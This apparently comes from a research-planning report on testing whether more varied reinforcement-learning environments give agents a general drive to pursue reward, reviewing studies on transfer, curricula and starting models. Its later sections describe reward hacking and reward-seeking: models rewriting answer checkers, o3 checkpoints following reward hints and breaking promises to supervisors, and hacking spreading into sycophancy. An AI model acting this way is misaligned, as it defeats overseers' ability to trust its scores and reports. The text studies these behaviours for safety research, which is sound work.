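#### Harness variety

Renaming the commands changes the harness, the software that connects the model to the environment. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) divided the harness into five components: the standing instructions, the tools, the format of the tools' output, the memory of earlier steps and the prescribed way of working. They wrote three versions of each component, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. The tools, for example, had their original names, related names plus some useless extra tools,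 or meaningless codes as names.

Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on one, 3, 18 or all 243 harnesses, for the same number of steps each time. The set of 18 was balanced, so that each version of a component appeared six times and each pairing of versions from two components appeared twice. They then tested the model on 18 other harnesses. On one benchmark of office-style computer tasks, the score rose from 37.3 with one training harness to 48.8 with three and 52.8 with the balanced 18. Training on all 243 gave a lower score than training on the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the test harnesses.

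A random set of 18 harnesses scored 47.9, below the balanced set of three. On a second benchmark, the random 18 beat the balanced three but again scored well below the balanced 18. An experimenter who compared only the random 18 with the balanced three would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two benchmarks about whether more variety helps.

Bai and colleagues had another model rate the agents' behaviour. The agents improved most at keeping track of progress, following the prescribed procedure and recovering from errors, which are general skills. Because the tasks and their scoring were identical under every harness, the gains are little evidence of whether the agents had become more inclined to work out what success means. The diversity experiment should use the same mix of harnesses in every arm.

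#### Richer states and longer plans

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines which properties of a single training environment best preserve a model's abilities in other environments. The study used four text environments: WebShop (a simulated online shop), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one of the four and tested it on the other three.

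For the version of the model that could start on all four environments, all twelve results on unfamiliar environments were lower after training than before, so transfer was negative at a dose of one. The loss was smallest after training on SciWorld, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld.

Liu and colleagues relate this order to two measures. State richness is the average number of characters in what the agent observes, and planning complexity is the average number of steps in an attempt, counting each failure as the maximum of 50 steps.

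| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Rank for preserving other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 1 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 2 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 3 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 4 |

The two best environments are high on both measures, and each of the others is low on one. Four environments can't establish a rule, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative. They ruled out one simpler explanation, that the model had learned less from Sokoban and so had less to forget. When they doubled the training on Sokoban, the model improved more on Sokoban than it had on ALFWorld or WebShop when trained on them, and it still kept more of its other abilities than after training on either of those.

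They then changed richness directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to the observations in about half of the training attempts. The combined success rate on unfamiliar environments rose by 7% after ALFWorld training, 33% after WebShop and 6% after Sokoban, relative to the same training without the extra text. The WebShop model's success rate on ALFWorld was 25.8% with the extra text and 17.0% without it, compared with 21.9% before any of this training. These gains came without any new environments, so an experimenter who adds environments with longer observations is changing both the number of environments and the richness of the observations.

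These results are also a reason not to sort environments into kinds by subject. The model trained on Sokoban succeeded on 13.0% of SciWorld tasks and the model trained on ALFWorld on only 10.0%, even though ALFWorld looks much more like SciWorld than Sokoban does. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve handling objects in rooms.

### Setting the doses

Researchers testing for a general drive should use the number of environments that differ in rules and in what counts as success as the main dose. Before training, they should also sort the environments into kinds by their actions, rules and scoring, so that they can separate the effect of number from the effect of kind. For example, if an agent trained on 64 environments of one kind differs from an agent trained on 64 environments spread over 16 kinds, the difference would point to the kinds, because the number is the same. Every arm should have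 a similar mix of text lengths and plan lengths.

The sets should be nested, so that each one contains all the smaller ones, as in the collections Zeng and colleagues built for RLVE. A simple way to do this is to put the whole pool in random order, within the limits set by the kinds, and take the first environment, the first four, the first sixteen and so on. Neighbouring doses then differ only by the environments the larger one adds. With separate random sets, a higher score at 16 than at 4 might only mean that the 16 happened to be better environments.

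Doses should grow by a constant factor, for example 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, because the threshold in the drive model depends on the drive's starting chance, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. For a drive that starts at 10%, the model estimates a threshold of 13 environments. The doses above would place it between 4 and 16, while equal steps of 64 would miss it. For a drive that starts at 1%, the estimates ran from 70 to more than 200, all between 64 and 256. A second round could test doses of about 90, 128 and 181 to narrow that range. It should use new training runs, because its doses would be chosen from the first round's results, which include chance variation. If the drive starts at 0.1%, the threshold is near 1,400, so a flat curve up to 256 could not rule it out.

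At small doses, researchers need to test several different sets, because the result can depend on which one they pick. Bai and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on four different single harnesses and tested each result on Claude Code, a commercial harness not used in training. The average scores ranged from 28.6 to 36.1, compared with 37.2 for the model trained on a balanced set of 18. The apparent benefit of going from 1 harness to 18 therefore ranged from 1.1 to 8.7 points, depending on the single harness used.

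The four scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points, some of which is training noise. If a set's effect were roughly the average of its members' effects, the spread between random sets of 16 would be a quarter of that, or less than a point. So extra sets help most at doses of 1 and 4. Repeating one set with new seeds doesn't replace them, because every repeat uses the same environments, which may be unusually good or bad.

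Researchers can combine nesting with repetition by dividing the pool into successively smaller blocks. A pool of 256 environments splits into four blocks of 64, each of those into four blocks of 16, and so on down to single environments. This gives four series of nested sets that share no environments up to a dose of 64 and merge at 256. Only one set is possible at 256, so repeated runs at that dose can differ only in their seeds, and the results depend on that particular pool.

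The last step is to include environments in which the likely proxies fail, and to include them evenly. Suppose a proxy fails in 2% of the pool and researchers draw the sets at random. The chance that a set contains at least one such environment then follows the coverage model for a single useful habit, rising from 2% at a dose of 1 to 99% at a dose of 256. If one such environment were enough to correct the agents, they would drop the proxy more often as the dose rose, and the S-shaped curve could be mistaken for the emergence of a general drive.

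Building the failures into every environment avoids this. As with the randomly placed coins, the proxy would fail in a fixed share of each environment's episodes, so the share would be the same at every dose, including a dose of 1. A share of 10% is a reasonable starting point because ordinary training corrected the agents in all three grid worlds at about that level. A second series with no such episodes would test the separate claim that many different environments are enough to stop agents from relying on proxies.

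It is harder to know which proxies to plan for. In another maze from the CoinRun paper, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agents ran straight through it in all 114 trials. Researchers can settle such questions before the main experiment with a small pilot, in which they train a few agents at the lowest dose, separate the features that accompanied reward one at a time, and see which ones the agents follow.

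## Training agents that differ only in their environments

Researchers have to train the arms so that any difference in behaviour comes from the environments alone. They can keep most settings the same across arms, including the starting model, learning algorithm, learning rate, batch size and maximum response length. But an agent trained in 256 environments can't match an agent trained in one on both total practice and practice per environment. The difficulty of the training problems causes a similar conflict.

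*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares two versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, one trained on 25,000 real problems from programming contests and the other on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four environments. The four-environment version did better on maths benchmarks outside its training, and the paper treats the number of environments as a further way to scale up reinforcement learning. But the source of the problems changed too, so the comparison can't show how much the number of environments contributed.

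### Equal practice in total or in each environment

Suppose researchers have enough compute for 1,024,000 training attempts per agent. With the batch size that Zeng and colleagues used, 128 problems with 16 attempts at each, that is enough for 500 updates of the model. The researchers can give every agent this total, or they can give each agent 4,000 attempts per environment, so that agents with more environments train on more attempts overall.

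| Environments | Attempts per environment if every arm gets 1,024,000 | Total attempts if every environment gets 4,000 | Updates in that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 256,000 | 16,000 | 8 |
| 16 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 31 |
| 64 | 16,000 | 256,000 | 125 |
| 256 | 4,000 | 1,024,000 | 500 |

If every agent gets the same total amount of training, the agent at dose 1 practises in its single environment 256 times as much as the agent at dose 256 practises in each of its own. The agent at dose 256 may then have weak habits specific to any one environment only because it had too little time there to form them. The agent at dose 1 may also have fit its environment so closely that it does worse elsewhere.

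If every environment gets equal practice, the largest arm trains 256 times longer than the smallest, so anything that grows with the amount of reinforcement learning will appear to grow with diversity. That effect can be large. In the puzzle experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, repeating the same 400 puzzles was enough to produce a general habit. The agent at dose 1 would also receive only two updates and would hardly differ from the starting model.

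Researchers can get both comparisons from one set of runs if they train every arm for 500 updates and save copies along the way. The copies saved after 2 updates at dose 1, after 8 at dose 4, and so on down the last column have all had about 4,000 attempts per environment. This works if the learning rate stays constant, as it did for Zeng and colleagues. If the rate falls towards the end of training, a copy saved halfway differs from an agent whose training was planned to stop there.

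Later copies allow a more useful comparison at 64,000 attempts per environment, but only for doses up to 16 environments. Extending it to 256 environments would take 16.4 million attempts, or 8,000 updates. The extra training is most worthwhile if the equal-total curve is flat or falls at the highest doses, because agents at those doses have practised each environment least and may have stopped training before a late drive could emerge.

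The equal-total curve would be flat if the drive depended only on total practice, and the curve with equal practice per environment would be flat if only that mattered. When both curves rise, neither factor alone explains the result, but the two together might. Both curves will rise if total practice strengthens the drive and long practice in one environment weakens it. No choice of budget can distinguish this from an effect of the number of environments itself, because that number, the dose, is the total divided by the practice per environment. The ambiguity does limited harm because the drive model includes much the same effect, in which long practice in one environment improves local skill until the drive is no longer useful.

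Training attempts can also be longer in some environments than in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) allowed language-model agents up to 5 turns per training attempt in a question-answering environment and up to 30 in a household one. An agent trained only on household chores could make six times as many decisions in the same number of attempts as one trained only on question answering. Matching plan lengths across arms reduces this problem, and researchers can also report turns and words generated alongside attempts.

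### A template for the skill half

The RLVE experiment by Zeng and colleagues is the most complete published template. Their smallest training set contained only a multiplication environment. The set of 4 added division, sorting and a number game, the set of 16 added puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network, and the set of 256 added 240 more environments. They trained four starting models on each set under identical setups, which amounts to the equal-total budget. They then tested the models on 50 problems from each of the 50 held-out environments, 2,500 in all. Larger training sets improved results for all four models.

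The arms have the same training settings within each starting model, but not across models. The largest model had a lower learning rate and a shorter response limit than the other three, so the height of its curve isn't comparable with theirs.

#### Why the difficulty has to adapt

Each RLVE environment has a difficulty setting that starts at 0 and has no upper limit. In the sorting environment, it controls the length of the list, which is about 3 numbers at level 0 and 20 at level 20. The formula for the length gives more than 40,000 numbers at level 100.

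An agent starts with only level-0 problems. The next level opens once the agent has made at least 128 attempts at its hardest open level and at least 90% of them were correct. The program draws problems evenly from the open levels and keeps at most four open, closing the easiest when a fifth would open. Each environment has its own levels, so an agent can be at level 9 in sorting and still at level 0 in Sudoku.

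Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of fixed difficulty by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. They tracked the share of problems on which the model's 16 attempts received different rewards. The model learns only from those problems, because the algorithm works by comparing better attempts with worse ones. When they drew problems only from levels 0 and 1, the model eventually solved all of them, so the share fell to zero and learning stopped. When they drew from levels 0 to 100, the share stayed low because most problems were too hard for the model. The share stayed highest with adaptive difficulty.

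If difficulty were fixed in a dose-response experiment, some agents would stop learning sooner than others. An agent with a million attempts at easy multiplication would master it early and learn nothing from the rest of its training. An agent with 4,000 attempts in each of 256 environments might never master them and would still be learning at the end. Its better transfer would look like an effect of variety, even though the single-environment agent had run out of problems it could learn from.

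A single well-chosen difficulty range would not solve this. When Zeng and colleagues trained on all 256 environments together, the hardest level reached after 400 updates varied from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of these levels but gave worse results than adaptive difficulty for all four models.

Even with adaptive difficulty, the arms train on problems of different difficulty. At RLVE's settings, the model attempts at least 384 problems per update and learns from 128 of them. With one environment and four open levels, about 1,500 attempts per update fall on the hardest level, enough to open a new level every update. With 256 environments, only about 6 do, so a new level takes roughly 21 updates. The low-dose agent can therefore reach very long multiplications while the high-dose agent is still on short versions of every task, even though each finds its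 own problems about equally challenging. Capping every arm at the levels the largest arm reaches would equalize the difficulty but bring back the stalling. Researchers should accept the gap and record the levels each agent reaches.

They should also check that an agent at dose 256 is learning from all 256 environments. The program draws environments at equal rates, but the algorithm discards every problem on which all attempts received the same reward. An environment that is too hard even at level 0 may contribute almost nothing, so the true dose could be well below 256. Counting the problems kept from each environment would show whether this happens.

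Learning can stall for reasons other than difficulty. Xu, Xiao and colleagues note in *SCALER* that progress also slows when a few recurring problem patterns dominate training. This would affect the lowest doses most, and adjusting the difficulty can't prevent it.

#### What the template leaves out

RLVE measures whether a model answers correctly. Each question includes the criteria for a correct answer, and the model replies once, so it never has to work out what success means.

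The test environments also come from the same hand-built suite as the training environments. Judging by their names, four of the held-out environments (a skyscraper puzzle, a countdown number game, a minimum-spanning-tree problem and a subgraph-matching problem) each have a close counterpart in the training pool. All four counterparts appear only in the set of 256, so some of the gain between 16 and 256 environments may come from practice on problems similar to those in the test.

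The experiment has a single nested series, so its result at dose 1 applies only to multiplication. The paper doesn't report repeated seeds either. Each training run took between 350 and 1,500 hours on an H100 graphics processor, so five doses with five seeds each would take between 8,750 and 37,500 hours.

Researchers would also need to extend the method from puzzles to agents. Hugging Face's *Ecom-RLVE* begins to do this with eight shopping environments, such as returns and order tracking, in which a model holds a conversation and uses tools. Twelve separate settings control difficulty, instead of one. The developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 300 updates and describe their results as early.

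### Transfer between five agent environments

Xi and colleagues measured how training in one environment affects an agent's performance in others. They trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on one environment at a time and tested each resulting model on all five: WebShop (the simulated online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in a text version of Minecraft), ALFWorld (the household chores) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world). The table gives the change in score, in points, from the untrained model.

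| Training environment | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Scores on unfamiliar environments rose by an average of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, but individual results varied widely. Of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unfamiliar test environment, 28 improved and 12 got worse.

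The clearest successful transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the smaller model gained 7.7 points and the larger 18.5. Before training, the agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar. After learning to answer questions with a search engine, it searched for the key details and picked them out of the results. The worst failure was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the larger model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

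Habits are enough to explain both results. Searching for key details happens to fit two environments, and choosing from a list fails when the list is missing. An arm that includes BabyAI might therefore transfer poorly because of one feature of BabyAI's interface, whatever the arm's dose. Researchers should keep the share of environments that offer aids like this list the same in every arm, as they should with proxies.

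The study doesn't provide a dose-response curve. It compares many single environments and some pairs, and the agents trained on all five had no unfamiliar environment left to be tested in.

### The order of training

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model on environments in sequence, moving on once it had learned the current one. After all five, it scored about as well on them as a model trained on a random mixture, and the order made little difference. But the order sometimes had a large effect on scores in unfamiliar environments. A model trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft, and 10 points higher on ALFWorld, than one trained on the same two in reverse. These are among the larger order effects in the study, and they are several times the average gain from training on a single environment. The researchers suggest that BabyAI is an easier first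 stage because it gives detailed feedback.

Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the order of training can also change what an agent pursues. They trained 298 small maze-running agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents in a second stage with a different object as the goal. Finally, they tested each agent on 276 different pairs of objects, one pair at a time, including some with colours or shapes it had never seen.

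For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a single score to every object. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The choices also reflected an agent's whole history, since after the second stage it often still valued features of its first goal, even when the second goal lacked them.

To explain this, Brown and Young proposed a method called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's choices from its training history. The method gives each colour and shape a weight, and an object's value is the sum of the weights of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises that goal's value to a ceiling and divides the increase among its features.

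As a simplified example, suppose the ceiling is 4, all weights start at 0, and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 2 each. A red diamond then has a value of 2 because it is red. A second stage with the red diamond as the goal adds only 2 more, which raises red to 3 and diamond to 1.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
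| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Both goals mixed throughout | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If the agent in the first row has to choose between a blue cross and a blue diamond, it should favour the cross, although its most recent training rewarded it for reaching a diamond. This is because the weight already on red limited how much it learned about shape in the second stage. With mixed training, the agent should have no preference. In the experiments, a shared feature did gain strength over two stages and limit the learning of new ones. The full method also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and shape generally mattered more than colour.

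The order of the stages accounted for only a small part of the variation in these agents' choices. A version of the method that ignored order predicted the choices almost as well as the full version, while one that considered only the last stage did worse. Each agent had a single seed and a small network, and none went through more than two stages, so the result is only suggestive for language models.

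Training on one environment after another would still be a poor choice for a dose-response experiment, because the number of stages would grow with the dose. In an arm with 256 environments, the agent would have finished the first one 255 stages before the end of training, while in an arm with one, all the practice would be recent. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by drawing an environment at random for each new problem, and every arm should do the same throughout training.

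### The starting model

Mixing the environments doesn't remove the effect of a language model's earlier training. Pretraining on text has already exposed it to more varied situations than any list of environments, and many models have had reinforcement learning as well. One of the four starting models used by Zeng and colleagues, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had already trained for over 20,000 processor hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic, science and instruction following. When such a model trains on multiplication alone, its dose of 1 is added to varied earlier training.

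A model's earlier training can hide or exaggerate the effect of adding environments. Another 3,600 processor hours on its original problems raised ProRL-1.5B-v2's average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 0.49 points, while about 1,100 hours on 400 RLVE environments raised it by 3.37. The RLVE environments also used adaptive difficulty, so variety may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that has stopped improving on one kind of problem may gain a lot from a few new environments, while a model without that earlier training may gain just as much from more training of any kind.

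The same training can raise one starting model's score and lower another's. In the study by Xi and colleagues, BabyAI training lowered the larger Qwen model's WebShop score but raised the smaller one's from 15.3 to 28.4. WebShop training raised the smaller model's ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 23.1 and lowered the larger one's from 26.6 to 24.1. It also lowered the ALFWorld score of an 8-billion-parameter model in the study by Liu and colleagues. Weaker models do not always gain more, since TextCraft training lowered the smaller Qwen model's ALFWorld score and raised the larger one's. There is no obvious rule for predicting these effects, so a dose-response curve from one starting model may not hold for another.

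For the drive hypothesis, the most important property of the starting model is how often it already reasons about what counts as success. If a pretrained model does this in 10% of its attempts, the drive model predicts a threshold of about 13 environments. The pretrained model might then show the drive at every dose above the lowest two or three, and its curve would look almost flat.

Researchers can estimate the starting chance by sampling the starting model's attempts in the environment pool and counting those that show such reasoning. If the chance is about 0.1%, 16,000 attempts should contain about 16 cases, enough to estimate the chance to within roughly half its value. They could also use the estimate to judge whether a top dose of 256 is high enough.

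Researchers should then run the whole series from at least two starting models, one with only pretraining and one that has already had varied reinforcement learning. If the drive model is right, the threshold should come at a lower dose for whichever model starts with the drive more often. A third series could use small networks trained from scratch, like those of Brown and Young, which have no earlier training to complicate the measurement of dose. But such agents can't read instructions, so their results would provide little evidence about how a language model works out what a new task requires.

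## Choosing the test tasks and the measure

After training, every agent takes the same tests. Researchers need tasks at several known distances from the training environments, because the two hypotheses predict different results only on distant tasks. They also need separate scores for what an agent can do and what it pursues.

### Tasks at three distances from training

Suppose the first environment in a nested series is a delivery game. The agent types directions to drive a van around a town and earns a point for each parcel it delivers. Every agent in the series has practised this game, whatever its dose, so researchers can build the nearer test tasks by changing the game step by step.

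| Distance | Test task | What carries over from the delivery game |
|---|---|---|
| Same rules, new instances | A town with a different street map | Commands, rules and scoring |
| Same family, new rules | Parcels that spoil and a van with limited fuel | Commands and the aim of delivering |
| New actions and new scoring | The warehouse from the introduction, where the agent orders stock and loses points for empty shelves and unsold goods | No command, rule or scoring method |

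Only the warehouse task can separate the hypotheses. The new street map mainly checks that training worked, since agents with a general drive and agents with a stock of delivery habits should both cope with it. If every arm gets the same total practice, agents at low doses should do best on this map because they have played the delivery game most. The spoiling parcels test how much delivery habits still help, since "deliver the nearest parcel first" earns points, but fewer than a route that takes the perishable parcels first.

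The warehouse also has to be very different from all 256 environments in the pool, not just from the delivery game. If the pool contained another stock-keeping game that was added only at dose 256, agents at that dose would improve at the warehouse because they had trained on a similar game, and the improvement could be mistaken for a new drive. The RLVE experiment by Zeng and colleagues has this weakness, because some of its test puzzles have close counterparts only in its largest training set.

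### Checking that a task is structurally novel

Researchers can first list the observations, commands, rules and scoring of every training environment, then discard any candidate task that shares its commands or scoring method with one of them. The list may omit a shared feature, so they can also test trained agents. If an environment teaches a habit that helps with a candidate task, an agent trained only in that environment should do better on the task than the starting model. A task passes if no such agent improves on the starting model.

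Checking every environment in the pool separately would take 256 training runs. If the pool divides into 16 kinds of 16 environments, researchers can train one agent per kind and cover the pool in 16 runs. Each agent then gets less practice in each environment, so a habit that takes long to learn might not form. Neither method detects habits that help only in combination. Sixteen kinds make 120 pairs, and researchers could probably test only a few.

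"Gains nothing" can only mean that any gain is too small for the test to detect. If the starting model succeeds on 10% of warehouse attempts, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 6 points with 200 attempts per agent. Detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 1,800 attempts per agent.

Whether to drop a task also depends on which agents improve at it. If only the agents trained on trading games improve at the warehouse task, some trading habit probably helps there, and researchers should drop the task. If agents from all 16 kinds improve about equally, the cause may be a feature common to the whole pool, a general skill, or an early general drive. Researchers should then keep the task and report it separately, because dropping it would discard the evidence the experiment is meant to find.

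A task that no agent could do would also pass the check, so researchers should confirm that an agent trained directly on the warehouse can learn it. They should also confirm that the warehouse reports contain enough information for a careful agent to work out the scoring.

### What an agent can do and what it pursues

On most held-out tasks, an agent with a general drive and an agent with enough useful habits would act alike. Performance on these tasks gives the neutral skill score, which measures capability. In a conflict test, scoring well and pursuing the intended aim require different actions, so the agent's choice shows which one it follows. The CoinRun levels with a moved coin were an early, similar test, in which the goal and a proxy for it called for different actions.

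*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a forum post, describes a very small conflict test for language models. The prompt asks for one kind of number but includes a hint that another kind earns the reward. The post tests checkpoints, or saved copies, from the capability-focused part of OpenAI's o3 training run. A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or the released o3. The models didn't follow the hint when its label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so they weren't simply copying whatever the prompt contained. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned.

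Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a conflict test that measures exactly both whether the model earns the reward and whether its answer is correct. The model must combine a list of numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its answer file and the program that checks the answer. Training rewards the model whenever the check passes, while a hidden score records whether the arithmetic is right. A model that rewrites the check to always pass can therefore earn the reward without getting the arithmetic right. The researchers count this as reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

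They also tested the models on ordinary coding problems, where cheating is harder to identify because a solution that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may just contain a bug. They therefore used a second language model to judge whether each solution involved cheating, for instance by copying the expected answers into the code. Its agreement with human judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

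The cheating rate depends on which attempts researchers count. Suppose one agent passes the visible tests on 10 problems out of 100, 4 of them by cheating, and another passes 80, 8 of them by cheating. Among all attempts, the cheating rates are 4% and 8%, so the weaker agent looks more honest. Among passing attempts, the rates are 40% and 10%. Khalifa and colleagues count only passing attempts because a failed attempt doesn't show how the agent would have earned the reward.

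That method has another flaw in a dose-response experiment. If an agent cheats on the same 8 problems while its honest passes rise from 12 to 72, the share of its passes that are cheats falls from 40% to 10%. So if skill grows with dose, agents could appear to become more honest only because they need to cheat less often. Researchers should report both rates and include problems that nobody can solve honestly, where every pass is a cheat.

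### Reversing what a model believes about the grader

Another weakness of stating the grader's preference in the prompt is that a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, yet its answer would have counted as loyalty to users.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) avoids this by training the belief into the model. Its method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning (Contrastive SDF), takes an existing model and trains it further on articles, memos and textbook passages that another language model has written as though an invented fact were true.

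The method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a feature of the model's output that has no correct value. One example is whether Python code builds a list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, or with an explicit loop.
2. They write two fictional worlds. In one, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
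3. They turn each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, and finetune one copy of the model on each world.
4. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each uses comprehensions.

Let G be the grader, D the opposing authority and f the feature, such as comprehensions. The grader gap is

rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

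A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 points, and one that always followed the opposing authority would have a gap of −100. A gap of zero could mean that the model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight.

The same calculation works for features that matter more than coding style. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and can then finish its task only by breaking the promise. After reading that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time, a gap of 78 points. An early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

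Percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore also calculate the gap in log-odds, converting each rate r to ln(r/(1 − r)) before subtracting. A rise from 50% to 60% is about 0.4 on this scale, and a rise from 85% to 95% is about 1.2. The dose-response experiment would need this correction too, since different training could leave agents with different starting habits, such as using comprehensions almost every time.

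#### The opposing authority and the controls

The first version of the method, which had no opposing authority, failed. Models trained to please one particular party changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model might write what the grader likes because it assumes users like it too. Documents in which the grader and users want opposite things rule out that explanation.

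The researchers used three opposing authorities: the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The regulation serves as a control, since a coding model's choices have little reason to depend on it. The researchers matched the documents for length, number and tone, so that neither side got more or friendlier coverage. The documents describe only each party's preferences and never show an AI system acting on them, because the model might copy the example. They also repeated the measurement on two other style choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors.

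#### Validation on models with known aims

To test whether the gap identifies what a model is aiming at, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the user or the leadership. On short Python tasks, every copy sided with the party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing copy had an 81-point gap against the user. The results mostly held across four sets of coding tasks, but on three of them the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suggest that the original model already favoured the grader and that this copy had learned its role least well.

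They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour on the choice between comprehensions and loops.

| Model | Before training on cheating | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the cheating methods that these models had learned, so the rise suggests a broader sensitivity to graders. Redwood's staff had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to cheat than Kimi K2.5, and the sizes of the gaps match that judgment. The measurement on Kimi may also be less reliable because the documents concerned OpenAI, which did not make Kimi.

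#### More training, not more diversity

The o3 study applied the method to four checkpoints from a single training run, all from before safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 finetuned copies, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over each of the other parties grew during training. The gaps between those other parties changed little, which is evidence against the model having simply become more responsive to any authority. The grader's advantage grew clearly on short Python tasks and in the promise-breaking test, but unevenly on two other sets.

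This run varied the amount of training, not the diversity of environments, so the late checkpoint had more practice than the early one and presumably more skill. The result is equally consistent with a drive that grows with diversity and one that grows with practice in a fixed set of environments. It also comes from one run of one model family.

In a dose-response experiment, researchers would measure the gap in agents from every arm. Five doses and five seeds give 25 agents, so finetuning 36 copies of each would take 900 runs. Testing only the grader against the user, on three features in both directions, would take 150 runs. If every arm reads the same documents, any bias in them should affect all arms alike and matter little when comparing arms.

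Differences in how well the agents learn the documents are a bigger concern. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints learned the documents better, or reasoned at greater length and so recalled them more often, and concluded that these explanations didn't account for the rise. Agents at different doses could still differ in this way, so researchers should ask every finetuned copy what the grader prefers. This check is incomplete because models that answered such questions correctly sometimes failed to recall the same facts while working on a task. The method's developers also needed many attempts to make it reliable, so a gap near zero on a new model could be due to poor documents.

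The method doesn't reveal whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect another goal. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a commenter argued that a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid obvious cheating, because it reveals misalignment. The reply was that such a model could still cheat if it correctly expected no serious consequences from being caught on a toy task.

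Reading the model's reasoning is a poor substitute for measuring its actions. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any mention of the grader.

### Does exploiting flawed scoring spread?

Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, because a model can cheat out of narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without thinking about rewards. That habit is of no use in a conversation, so if training on flawed coding tests also makes a model flatter its users, the model must have learned something broader.

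In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to exploit flawed scoring in one of three domains: sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), length bias (padding answers) or code gaming (manipulating tests). They then measured exploitation in all three.

| Exploitation measured | Starting model | Trained on sycophancy | Trained on length bias | Trained on code gaming | Trained on all three |
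|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 41.8% | 58.7% | 68.9% |
| Length bias | 8.1% | 35.2% | 52.3% | 31.4% | 78.1% |
| Code gaming | 4.2% | 28.3% | 22.6% | 61.3% | 59.7% |

Sycophancy rose by 22.5 points after training on code gaming alone, although nothing in that training rewarded flattery. Exploitation rose by an average of 20 points across the six combinations in which the training and test domains differed.

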